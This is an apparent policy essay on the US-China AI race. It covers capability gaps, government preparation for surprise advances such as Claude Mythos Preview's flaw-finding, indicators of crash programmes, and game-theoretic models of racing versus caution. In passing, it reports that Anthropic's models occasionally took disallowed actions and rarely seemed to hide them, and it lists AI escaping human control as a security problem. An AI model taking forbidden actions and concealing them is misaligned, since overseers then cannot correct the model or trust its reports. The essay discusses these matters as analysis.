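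The long-run stability of the gap is also the main evidence for spillovers, though two developers working at the same pace would produce a stable gap too. The best test would be whether the gap changes when spillovers do. Ahmed and Huxiu both report that American firms have been cracking down on distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, while export controls limit China's access to chips. If the crackdown works, the gap should widen gradually. In the model, halving the spillover rate adds only a quarter of a month to the gap in the first month. The gap on the Artificial Analysis index widened too quickly in the autumn of 2026 for the crackdown to explain it, and release dates seem a more likely cause. If the gap were still growing a year later, that would be much better evidence for spillovers.

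The feedback rate $f$ is the least certain, and people often mistake a growing capability gap for it. Suppose AI speeds up research more as it becomes more capable, and the follower takes the same accelerating path as the leader, six months behind. The capability gap will grow because six months of progress is worth more each year, but the follower will still reach each level six months after the leader. Anthropic's acceleration is consistent with this pattern. The lead in time grows only if the leader moves faster at a given level of capability than the follower does when it reaches that level.

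Revenue growth is one way this could happen. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in the first part of 2026. Revenue buys computing power, which lets leaders run experiments that a follower at the same level couldn't afford. Cheap open-weight models weaken this effect by limiting what the leaders can charge. If American revenue keeps growing at such rates and Chinese developers can't buy chips to match, $f$ is above zero. Nobody can yet tell from public data whether it is above the spillover rate.

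## Preparing for advanced AI that arrives without warning

A surprise arrival is a large jump in AI capability that governments have not planned for, even if researchers have expected it for years. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked a US Senate subcommittee what the government would do if an AI laboratory announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of humans. Just over a year later, on 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which had found serious flaws in every major operating system. Although the subcommittee had heard Mitre's question, the government still had to improvise its response, and the Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an urgent meeting the same day.

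### Why an expected technology still surprises governments

Preparing is hard partly because nobody has agreed what would count as arrival. Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, call the threshold to AGI unknown and potentially unknowable. A government knows when a rival has tested a missile, but with AI it sees a series of releases, each somewhat better than the last, and no obvious moment to change its plans. Anyone waiting for a clear sign would have missed two fairly good ones. Models showed sophisticated hacking abilities throughout 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 made a notable jump in February 2026, according to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the American think tank IAPS.

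Developers also use their models before they announce them. Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before the launch. At the pace METR measured, a model six weeks newer can handle tasks that are about 30% longer. That gap is tolerable, but nothing requires developers to announce a model within six weeks. A developer that wanted its best model mainly for its own research would have little reason to reveal it.

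Abilities improve unevenly, so a general index can miss a dangerous one. The danger from Mythos Preview came from general improvements in the model, not from special training in cybersecurity, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, whose author discloses a fiancé at Anthropic. Developers may therefore not know in advance which dangerous ability their next model will have, and an intelligence service watching from outside has even less information.

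Some of the secrecy is reasonable, because details of unrepaired flaws would help attackers. Anthropic instead published cryptographic hashes of those details, short codes that can later prove what the company knew without revealing it now. But the public heard of the model two weeks before its launch only because of human error and a badly configured publishing system.

Officials also discount warnings from people with something to sell. Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI and crypto czar, said that whenever Anthropic scares people, one has to ask whether it is a tactic, but he advised taking this case seriously. His suspicion was reasonable, since AI companies can profit from a reputation for building powerful systems. But suspicion does harm when it keeps officials from investigating, because a government with access to the model can test it.

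### Telling when a crash programme has become feasible

A government could also cause the surprise by starting a secret programme after realising that enough money would produce AGI within a few years. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) asked how anyone could tell that such a programme had become feasible. They call the period in which it is feasible a runway. By then, researchers have made the main theoretical breakthroughs, and the remaining work is engineering that a huge budget can speed up.

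Levin and Maas base their argument on a problem's "surface area", meaning how easily people can divide it and work on the parts at the same time. In 1932 the United States could have spent 40% of its GDP on military uses of nuclear physics and probably still not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew what to spend the money on. By 1942 physicists had a list of separate problems, such as enriching uranium and shaping explosives. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each took about 0.4% of American GDP at their peak, which Levin and Maas convert to roughly $80 billion a year. The Large Hadron Collider cost about $475 million a year to build.

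The table lists six proposed signs that the surface area of AGI has grown large enough, and its last column applies them to late 2026.

| Sign | What it means | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate sub-problems | Researchers can list the parts that together would produce AGI | Weak, since people still disagree about what AGI is |
| A production function | Researchers know how much performance more computing power, data or training time will buy | Strong for tasks whose answers a computer can check |
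| Reliance on capital | Progress depends more on spending than on rare insights | Strong, and AI now does some of the researchers' work too |
| Parallel approaches | One failed idea doesn't stop the whole effort | Mixed, because the many developers pursue similar improvements |
| Fast feedback | Researchers soon learn whether an idea has worked | Strong in programming and mathematics, weaker elsewhere |
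| Behaviour of insiders | Companies and governments act as if they know something | Strong, but hard to interpret |

In 2020 Levin and Maas thought the runway probably still lay ahead. No AI laboratory had a budget of even a few billion dollars a year, and there were no credible reports of a secret state programme. Training GPT-3, the most surprising model of that year, had cost an estimated $12 million. In April 2026 Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free usage to help other organisations find flaws in their software. Computing power has changed more. If one American laboratory has the equivalent of 1.8 million B300 chips, as Huxiu reported, and each costs about $40,000 (an assumed round figure), its chips are worth about $72 billion. That is nearly the annual budget that Levin and Maas thought only a few rich states could afford.

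By the signs Levin and Maas proposed, AI research is much closer to a "runway", the stage at which a crash programme could greatly speed up progress, and may already have reached it. But private companies are doing most of the rapid development, much of it in public. Levin and Maas imagined a state spending ten to a hundred times as much as any existing project, but companies now spend so much that a state has much less room to outspend them. A government could still gain by pooling chips, staff and secrets that rival firms now keep apart. A crash programme would now probably look more like a merger of existing projects than a new laboratory, and planners should watch for that.

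The sixth sign, a sudden request for billions, has lost some of its value. It would have been informative when laboratories were poor, but outsiders can learn much less from it now that every leading developer is spending on that scale. Governments also watch one another, so Washington may read Beijing's spending as evidence of a runway when Beijing was only responding to Washington. Levin and Maas warned that once a state believes it can sprint to AGI, it will reason that its rival can too, and may start at once even if it is unsure.

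Such beliefs can be wrong. From 1983 to 1993 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent about $100 million a year on its Strategic Computing Initiative, pursuing what Levin and Maas say would now be called AGI, long before anyone knew how to build it. They argue that one success in ten attempts would still make the scenario worth taking seriously. That is fair, but each of the nine failures would also give rivals a reason to start their own programmes.

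Levin and Maas also allow that a single theoretical discovery, requiring few resources, could turn existing systems into AGI almost overnight, without any of the warning signs they describe. They think this unlikely because comparable achievements, from the atomic bomb to the Human Genome Project, took large-scale engineering. But these examples are all megaprojects, so it is unsurprising that they needed a lot of engineering. Planners should assign some probability to AGI arriving suddenly and prepare to respond after it does.

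### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's Mythos Preview is an example of a surprise that came from the leading developer. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, nearly all without human steering. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn ordinary user access into complete control of a machine. Anthropic withheld the model from general release and gave it to about fifty organisations so they could repair their systems.

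Britain's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated attack against a company network, with 32 steps that would take a person about 20 hours. According to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. But the network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would trigger alarms. The institute concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to them.

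Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding a flaw from building an attack that exploits it, two skills that headlines conflated. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure skill at building attacks, and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval 1 to 5 months).

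The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, but spending on the search had also risen sharply, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. In curl, a heavily audited code library already checked with several AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and reported four false positives.

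In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz sees no break in the trend after accounting for elapsed time and the model's larger size, but he considers the renewed ability to build larger models a break in itself. This is compatible with Epoch AI's finding, which is based on progress over calendar time. Calendar time matters more to a government, because it has to repair its networks by a certain date regardless of the new model's size.

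Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos first, followed by outside testers, including government organisations. By the launch, many partner companies had used it for several weeks. Platformer reports that Anthropic also briefed senior US officials beforehand, including officials at the agency that protects civilian networks (CISA) and the centre that tests AI models (CAISI). A week before the launch, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned the heads of AI and security companies on a call, according to Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026), citing CNBC. Bessent met bank CEOs on launch day, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026).

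Others waited longer. In mid-April the White House budget office told cabinet departments that it was preparing safeguards so that agencies could use a version of the model, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic briefed the agencies' chief information officers on 7 and 8 May, a month after the launch, and a House committee about a week later, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026). Bloomberg's *Mythos AI Sparks Fear and Confusion Among Global Finance Elite* (2026) reported that foreign finance officials who came to Washington in mid-April had far more questions than answers. The European Commission confirmed an agreement on access only on 1 June, according to the news site PPC Land.

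The US government changed its policy in eight weeks. Semafor's *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* reports that Bessent steered the administration away from a hands-off approach. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. Eight weeks is quick for a government, but it is longer than the period from first internal use to launch.

According to an update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the project's partners had found more than ten thousand serious software flaws by late May, and the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to checking and repairing them. Early warning therefore helps only to the extent that defenders can repair flaws in the time it gives them. To benefit from two months' notice, a state needs people who can fix old software, and it has to hire most of them before the notice arrives.

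How long rivals took to match the model depends on the skill. They may have been barely behind at finding flaws, since the start-up AISLE claimed that small open models could recognise several of Anthropic's showcase examples, though recognising a flaw is presumably easier than finding it in a large body of code. At exploiting flaws, Epoch AI still rated Mythos Preview well ahead of GPT-5.5 on 11 June, so the lead lasted at least two months. The dates for drawing level are projections. If OpenAI stayed three months ahead of the old trend, it would have caught up in August, four months after the launch. A developer exactly on the trend would have caught up in November, though Epoch AI's interval runs from July 2026 to May 2027. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, guessed in April that open-weight models would catch up at finding bugs in about six months.

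DeepSeek's R1, like the Soviet atomic test of 1949, showed that a follower was closer than people had assumed. The Chinese company released R1's weights on 20 January 2025, about four months after OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model. R1 came close to o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. A week later Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in a day. Much of the evidence that DeepSeek was catching up had been public since December, when it published the model on which R1 was built and put the cost of that model's final training run at under $6 million, a figure that many people mistook for the whole cost of development.

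The two surprises called for different responses. Anyone could download R1 and test it, so its abilities were soon clear, and the arguments over cost, chips and export controls could wait for a few months of evidence. Few outsiders could check Mythos Preview, but the flaws it found were real and needed repair at once. A government that had learned from R1 only to watch the follower more closely would have been watching the wrong developer in 2026.

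### The decisions a surprise forces

Mitre's testimony draws on a paper he wrote with Joel Predd, a RAND colleague, which sorts the dangers of AGI into five national security problems. These problems also work well as a checklist for the first days after AGI arrives without warning, since each calls for a different decision.

| Problem | What it means | Decision it forces |
|---|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | A sudden ability gives whoever has it first a decisive military advantage | Which military and civilian systems to protect first |
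| Systemic shifts | AI changes what makes armies and economies strong | Which agencies and forces adopt the technology, and how fast |
| Empowered nonexperts | AI teaches amateurs to make malware or other weapons | Whether to restrict release, and who gets access meanwhile |
| Artificial entities | An AI acts on its own, outside human control | Whether to run the model on sensitive networks, and who can shut it down |
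| Instability | Fear of a rival's progress provokes a crisis | What to tell rivals, and which of one's own moves might alarm them |

Mitre's example of a wonder weapon is a cyberattack so thorough that the victim can't strike back by the same means. Such an attack has to work almost everywhere at once. Mythos Preview was far from capable of this, since it completed its attack on the institute's undefended network in only 3 of 10 attempts. Even an attacker with a 95% chance of success against each of 20 independent networks would breach all 20 only 36% of the time. The chance is higher if the networks share the same flawed software, because they are then no longer independent. An early priority is therefore to find out which critical systems depend on the same code.

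Governments have more time to respond to systemic shifts. Mitre cites military history to argue that adopting a technology matters more than inventing it, and adoption takes years. A government that responds to a surprise by ordering every ministry to use the new model within a month is moving faster than it needs to, and may make the fourth problem worse. Anthropic calls Mythos Preview its best-aligned model to date but reports that its models had, on rare occasions, taken clearly disallowed actions, and even more rarely seemed to hide them. It held a 24-hour review, its first of that kind, before letting staff use the model widely. An agency with classified networks would want at least as much review before adopting a new model.

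Easing one problem can aggravate another, as Mitre stressed in a talk summarised in NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). For example, Project Glasswing kept the model from amateurs by limiting it to vetted defenders, but it also left a private American company holding attacks on software used worldwide. That gave foreign governments a reason for alarm and thieves a reason to try harder. Wider access would have eased the suspicion but increased the risk of misuse. Officials have to decide which problem is most urgent at the time and accept some setbacks on the others.

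### What a planner can prepare, and how it fails

Governments need a short list of indicators, chosen in advance. These four would have helped in 2026:

- A developer's staff start using a new model widely, especially after an unusual safety review.
- A model does much better on a private test that no earlier model had come close to finishing. GPT-5.5 looked level with Mythos Preview partly because both were near the top of older tests.
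- Effects appear outside the laboratory, such as a rise in newly reported software flaws. This evidence comes late, because organisations take time to publish flaws.
- A rival state abruptly changes its policy on AI research or puts opaque funding into private firms, as Levin and Maas suggest.

Most alarms will be false, even from a good indicator. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a real jump in any quarter, and an indicator goes off in 90% of the quarters with a jump and 10% of those without. The probability that an alarm is real is then

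$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.9}{0.02 \times 0.9 + 0.98 \times 0.1} \approx 0.16,$$

so officials would sit through about five false alarms for each true one, and by the sixth they might have stopped coming. If two such indicators go off together and their errors are independent, the probability rises to 62%. But errors are often shared. In April 2026 much of what officials, bankers and journalists knew came originally from one company. The first alarm should therefore trigger something cheap, such as a request for access and a few days of tests, and expensive measures should wait for evidence from a separate source.

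Tests can also miss a jump in capability. The AI Security Institute initially reported that Mythos Preview could not complete a simulated attack on industrial systems. Epoch AI notes that the version released in April later completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, while an earlier checkpoint was much weaker. A government that tests an old version may underestimate the current one.

Developers are the best source of early warning. The White House's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the scheme covers, using classified tests of their cyber abilities. The order rules out using these provisions to create any mandatory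 licence or approval.

This scheme is better suited to a repeat of the last surprise than to a different kind. The 30 days are counted back from a release to partners, so a developer that kept a model for its own research would never trigger them, even though a leader might pull away unseen by doing this. The scheme would also miss a model that jumped ahead in biology or AI research but had only ordinary hacking skills. A stronger rule would cover several abilities and require a report when staff start using a model widely.

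Compulsory reporting has drawbacks too. Each official who learns a laboratory's secrets is another person spies can get them from. Developers might test less so that they have less to report. And American rules don't bind laboratories in Beijing or Hangzhou, so each great power would know most about its own companies and have to guess about its rival's. A voluntary scheme depends on trust, which was scarce in April. Anthropic was in a legal fight with the Pentagon, and Platformer could not tell whether the government had accepted the company's offer to help test the model.

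Someone also has to make decisions in the first days. In April the Treasury took the lead, apparently because the first concern was the banks, and in June the Commerce Department made the most drastic decision. Whichever department feels threatened first is likely to define the problem. A plan should name one official who can call the meeting, and it should require someone who has tested the model and someone who runs the networks at risk to attend. *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, proposes a fixed procedure for such meetings. A small group will depend heavily on the company for its facts, but a large one may leak or stall. Even the June order was delayed. The White House abruptly postponed the signing of a nearly identical draft in late May, according to Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.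 Exercises can expose some of these faults beforehand.

Allies need to know early which of their systems are at risk and when they can have the tools to repair them. The United States was slow to tell them. The launch partners were all American organisations, and Fortune reports that many countries worried about depending on American technology when the US government had used supply chains as a weapon. An ally that learns of a danger from the newspapers has a good reason to look for another supplier, possibly a Chinese one. Telling more governments sooner also means more leaks, so the first message should cover defence and leave out how the model works.

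Rivals are harder to reassure. Chinese organisations use Linux too, and they benefit when someone repairs it. But a planner in Beijing could reasonably suspect that American agencies had kept a few flaws secret for their own use, particularly as Anthropic's announcement called for the United States and its allies to keep a "decisive lead" in AI. Washington might use the incident channel that the two governments have announced to say that the capability exists, that companies are using it for repairs, and that it will publish fixes for shared software. Beijing can't fully verify any of this, and the message would confirm that the capability is real and worth stealing. Silence still seems more dangerous once the news is public, because it leaves Beijing to imagine the worst.

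### Acting before the facts are confirmed

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic responded by shutting both off for everyone (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. without specific reasons. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, but it said the demonstration it reviewed had turned up only minor, previously known flaws that other public models could also find.

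The government's fuller reasons may have been classified, and it had a decent case for acting first. If a public model can help criminals break into hospitals or power stations, each day of delay may do irreversible harm, while a suspension can be reversed. Officials lifted the controls on 30 June after the company added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*, so the pressure may have achieved something. But the order also took the tools away from defenders, including allies, and if Anthropic was right about the other models, attackers lost very little. A better emergency power would cover every model with the same ability, require officials to share their evidence with the company, at least in secret, and expire after a week or two unless officials renewed it.

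Repairing software, guarding model weights, asking for access and calling allies are worth doing even if the alarm proves false. Steps that are hard to reverse, such as announcing that a rival has reached AGI, starting a crash programme, seizing a company or attacking a data centre, should wait until a source that didn't raise the alarm confirms it. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) urges leaders to be ready to adapt their plans to events that could force decisions on them within the decade. Such readiness is sensible, but a government that also assumes the worst about its rival's progress may cause the crisis it is preparing for.

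Mitre warns that what states believe about AGI could matter as much as the technology, and the figures from 2026 are easy to misread. A planner in Beijing would be wrong to add the seven months by which Mythos Preview beat the trend to China's average lag of seven months in general capability, and conclude that China was fourteen months behind in cyberattack. The first figure compares the model with a trend and covers mainly one skill, while the second comes from general tests. The planner would also be assuming that the American military was already using a model that the company had withheld. Washington could make the opposite mistake after another release like R1, and take one strong Chinese model as proof that a secret programme had overtaken the United States. Before acting on such a belief, either government should ask its analysts what evidence they would expect if the rival were six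 months further behind than they think, and whether they have seen it.

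## Choosing between speed and caution

Once a government has dealt with the first days of a surprise, it has to choose how fast its developers should move. It can push them to go as fast as they can, even if that takes money, staff and testing time away from safety, or it can accept slower progress to allow more care. The right choice depends partly on what its rival does, which it can't observe well. It also depends on how much better it is to reach AGI first than second, and on how much danger haste creates for everyone.

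### RAND's two-country game

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models this choice as a simple game. Two countries each choose, once and without seeing the other's choice, between a cautious pace and a fast one that gives less priority to managing risk. One of them is certain to reach AGI first and receives a payoff of $A$. The other receives $B$, the value of adopting the technology second. If both choose the same pace, they are equally likely to win. If only one rushes, the cautious country still wins with probability $x$, where $x$ is less than one half. If either rushes, both countries' payoffs fall by $c$, which represents dangers such as losing control of an AI, giving amateurs access to new weapons, or starting a war.

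These rules give a country the following expected payoffs:

| | Rival is cautious | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Country is cautious | $0.5A + 0.5B$ | $xA + (1-x)B - c$ |
| Country rushes | $(1-x)A + xB - c$ | $0.5A + 0.5B - c$ |

Rushing raises a country's expected prize by $(0.5 - x)(A - B)$ whatever the rival does. Against a fast rival this gain is free, because the rival has already created the danger, so a country facing a fast rival always does better by rushing too. Against a cautious rival, rushing brings on the cost $c$, and it pays only if

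$$(0.5 - x)(A - B) > c.$$

Suppose $A = 100$, $B = 20$ and $x = 0.3$. The gain from rushing is then $0.2 \times 80 = 16$. The table shows the results for two values of the shared cost, and for a case in which coming second is worth 70 instead of 20.

| Case | Rush alone | Both cautious | Both rush | Cautious alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $B = 20$, $c = 10$ | 66 | 60 | 50 | 34 |
| $B = 20$, $c = 25$ | 51 | 60 | 35 | 19 |
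| $B = 70$, $c = 10$ | 81 | 85 | 75 | 69 |

With $B = 20$ and $c = 10$, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 66 instead of 60 by rushing against a cautious rival, and 50 instead of 34 by rushing against one that also rushes. Both therefore rush and get 50 each, although each would get 60 if both were cautious. Neither has much reason to trust the other's promise to hold back, since each would gain by breaking its own.

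When the shared cost rises to 25, rushing against a cautious rival lowers a country's payoff from 60 to 51, so neither country has a reason to rush if the other is cautious. But mutual rushing is also stable, since a country facing a rushing rival gets 35 by rushing and 19 by being cautious. This is a coordination game, in which two governments could agree completely about the danger and still rush because each expects the other to.

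The payoffs also determine how confident a government should be that its rival will be cautious before it holds back. Let $q$ be the probability that the rival will be cautious. Rushing always gains 16, but it adds the loss of 25 only if the rival is cautious, because a rushing rival would cause that loss anyway. Caution is therefore the better choice when $25q > 16$, or when $q$ is above 64%. In general, the confidence required is the gain from rushing divided by the shared loss. A government that thinks the danger is enormous can hold back on fairly weak evidence that its rival will be cautious.

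### What closeness does to the incentive

Competitive coexistence mainly raises $B$, the follower's payoff. If a follower can copy, buy or rebuild the leader's technology within months, it may lose little by coming second. With $B = 70$, the gain from rushing falls to $0.2 \times 30 = 6$, and even the lower cost of 10 is enough to make mutual caution stable. Technology-sharing bargains could also raise $B$. This is a good reason to doubt that close rivals must race, even if their governments care only about their own countries.

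Closeness can also have the opposite effect, because it may lower $x$. A few months saved on testing will rarely change who wins if one country is three years ahead, but they may decide the race if the two are level. Suppose $B$ stays at 70 but a cautious country's chance against a fast one falls from 0.3 to 0.1. The gain from rushing is then $0.4 \times 30 = 12$, which exceeds the loss of 10, and the prisoner's dilemma returns. Coexistence therefore favours caution only if it shrinks the difference in payoff between first and second place by more than it raises the value of a small gain in speed.

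The value of second place could change quickly too. At the pace METR measured in late 2026, a follower six months behind has models that can handle tasks about a third as long as the leader's models can. If progress accelerated sharply near AGI, a six-month lead would matter far more, and $B$ would fall just as the choice became urgent. Governments also act on their beliefs about $A$ and $B$, as the players in RAND's exercises did.

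### When countries can change their minds

Governments revise their policies as they go, so Abraham and colleagues also let the game run for many rounds. In ordinary repeated games, the threat of future punishment can keep players cooperating, provided they don't know which round is the last. If they do know, they defect in the last round, which leaves them no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

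The race to AGI is unusual because AGI's arrival ends the game. In each round, nobody reaches AGI with probability $p$. If so, the countries collect an interim return, such as income from ordinary AI products, and play again. This return is $C$ for each country if both are cautious and $D$ if both rush. If only one rushes, it gets $F$ and the other gets $E$. With probability $1 - p$, AGI arrives and the countries receive the payoffs from the one-round game.

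If each country fixes its pace at the start, mutual caution is stable when

$$\frac{1-p}{p}\big[(0.5-x)(A-B) - c\big] < C - F.$$

In the prisoner's dilemma above, rushing alone gains 16 and loses 10, for a net gain of 6. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, caution has to earn only 0.67 more per round than rushing alone does. If the chance is 50%, it has to earn 6 more. Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation is easier when AGI is unlikely to come soon, but this holds only if caution is more profitable in the meantime. It might be, if customers pay extra for AI they can trust. The leading companies' fast-growing revenue suggests that speed pays better, and in that case no value of $p$ can sustain cooperation in this version of the prisoner's dilemma.

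Cooperation becomes much easier if countries can respond to each other. Suppose both remain cautious until one rushes, after which both rush for good, a strategy known as a grim trigger. Mutual caution then lasts when

$$c + \frac{p}{1-p}(C - D) > (1-p)(0.5-x)(A-B) + p(F-D).$$

If the interim returns are all equal, this condition reduces to $c > (1-p)(0.5-x)(A-B)$. A country that cheats gains its advantage only if AGI arrives before its rival reacts, but cheating starts a race that eventually imposes the shared cost on both countries. With a gain of 16 and a cost of 10, two countries can stay cautious as long as the chance of AGI in any one round is below 62.5%. If they play only once, the same numbers produce a prisoner's dilemma.

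A round in this calculation is the time a country needs to notice cheating and respond. Suppose the shared cost is only 2, so that caution lasts only if the chance of AGI per round is below 12.5%. If AGI has a 20% chance of arriving each year, a country that takes a year to notice and respond can't deter its rival from cheating. A country that takes six months can, because the chance of AGI in that time is just under 11%. But changes of pace are hard to see. After eleven weeks inside Anthropic, METR could estimate the company's change of pace only roughly, and a government watching a reluctant rival from outside would probably need longer.

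### What the game leaves out

The most questionable assumption is that $c$ is the same whether one country rushes or both do. This makes caution by one side pointless, since holding back gives up part of the prize without reducing the danger. Abraham and colleagues list this among the model's limitations, and relaxing it can change the result. Suppose one fast country creates a cost of 10 and two create a cost of 30. Against a cautious rival, a country still does better by rushing (66 instead of 60), but against a fast rival it now does better by holding back (34 instead of 30). This is the game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way, and the danger is that both commit to speed before either backs down. If the costs were 25 and 45, caution would be the better choice whatever the rival did.

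A second fast project probably adds a lot to the risk of losing control of AI. If two independent projects each have a 10% chance of a disastrous failure, the chance that at least one fails is 19%. This gives a government some reason to keep its own developers careful even if it thinks the other side is reckless.

In the game, both governments also have the same view of the danger. If Washington put the shared cost at 25 and Beijing put it at 10, Beijing would rush regardless of what it expected Washington to do, and Washington, knowing this, would rush as well. The same would happen if the estimates were reversed. Because one less worried government is enough to make both rush, persuading it that the danger is real may achieve more than any promise of restraint.

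The game also has simpler omissions. If second place were worth more than first, for example because the follower could learn from the leader's accidents, neither country would want to rush. A country that rushed might also cause a small accident and a public backlash that slowed it down, so rushing would help it less than it does in the game. The game also leaves out sabotage and treats each country as a single player that can set its companies' pace. That is a strong assumption about the United States, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are racing one another as well as China.

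### More teams, and better knowledge of rivals

Much of the later work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), in which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied races with any number of teams. In their model, each team has some level of capability and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. A team's performance is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest performance wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, there is a 30% chance of a disaster that harms everyone.

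*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) restates the formulas for this model and extends it. The table below gives the chance of disaster under the original model in a harsh case, where the teams' capabilities are drawn uniformly between 0 and 2 and each team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
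|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Extra teams raise the danger because each is less likely to win if it is careful, and so loses less by taking risks. The top two teams are also likely to be closer in capability. A third team can lower the danger if the teams barely mind losing and know only their own capabilities, since the winner of a larger field tends to be more capable and has less need to take risks. But Chinese and American developers probably do mind losing, and there are more than two of them. On this model, three American companies and several Chinese ones within a year of the frontier make a more dangerous race than one project in each country would.

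More surprisingly, danger rises from left to right as the teams learn more. Teams can relax if they discover they are far apart, but they drop their safety measures to get ahead if they discover they are level. In this harsh case, the leader's safety level is only as high as its lead over the runner-up, so a leader ahead by 0.1 has a 90% chance of causing a disaster.

Emery and colleagues show that this result depends heavily on the assumption that the best performer always wins. They add an element of luck, so that if two teams' performances are $k_1$ and $k_2$, the first wins with probability

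$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-m(k_1 - k_2)}}.$$

The number $m$ measures how much an edge improves a team's chance of winning. A team with an edge of 0.1 has a 52% chance of winning when $m = 1$, 65% when $m = 6$ and 88% when $m = 20$. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model is the extreme case in which $m$ is infinite and any edge guarantees victory.

A more decisive race is more dangerous under most conditions, because cutting corners raises the chance of winning by more. Decisiveness also determines whether knowing a rival's position is harmful. When Emery and colleagues simulated two fierce rivals, sharing knowledge of capabilities made disaster more likely only when decisiveness ($m$) was above about 6. In less decisive races it made disaster less likely, because teams stopped taking risks when they could see they were far apart. Without that knowledge, they kept cutting corners in case the race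 was close.

The same paper shows that teams can take less care when the loser's safety also matters. In the original model, only the winner's carelessness can cause a disaster. If the loser's safety counts for half of the total, each team starts to rely on the other's care, and two fierce rivals who know nothing about anyone's capability keep only 55% as much safety as in the original model. This is relevant to coexistence, where the follower has powerful systems of its own when the leader reaches AGI.

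It isn't clear how decisive the race to AGI is. Emery and colleagues suggest that small leads matter more if progress comes from adding computing power to known methods than if researchers are still searching among many ideas. In late 2026 developers could predict quite well how much extra computing power would improve performance on tasks with checkable answers, which suggests a decisive race. Progress on judgement was harder to predict. If the race is decisive, the July 2026 reports that China was only weeks behind were more dangerous than the December estimates of a longer lag, whichever were more accurate. A government that publishes its estimate of the gap should at least include the uncertainty, since a false report of a tie could provoke the same behaviour as a real tie.

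### The case for speed

The simplest argument for racing is that the rival will race anyway, and in the RAND game a country sure of this should usually race too. Some also argue that speed is good for safety. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that with a healthy lead, the United States could give up part of it to work on alignment, which means making AI systems act as people intend. Supporters of racing add that alignment researchers need powerful models to study and to work with, so slowing frontier development would slow their research too. And if AGI can cure diseases and make people much richer, each year of delay leaves people sick and poor for longer.

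*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes a more unusual argument for speed, by the political scientist Sarah Kreps. She thinks the most dangerous time is the period before AGI, when each state knows that something powerful is coming but can't tell what the other has. States that can't distinguish defensive preparations from offensive ones assume the worst. Such uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962. Getting through the pre-AGI period quickly would leave less time for a fatal misjudgement.

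Kreps also expects AGI itself to calm relations. Governments could use it to forecast what sanctions or a blockade would do, or how a rival would interpret a military exercise. She proposes that states and companies build separate simulation systems with shared rules for testing them. Even distrustful rivals might then reach similar forecasts of a move's consequences.

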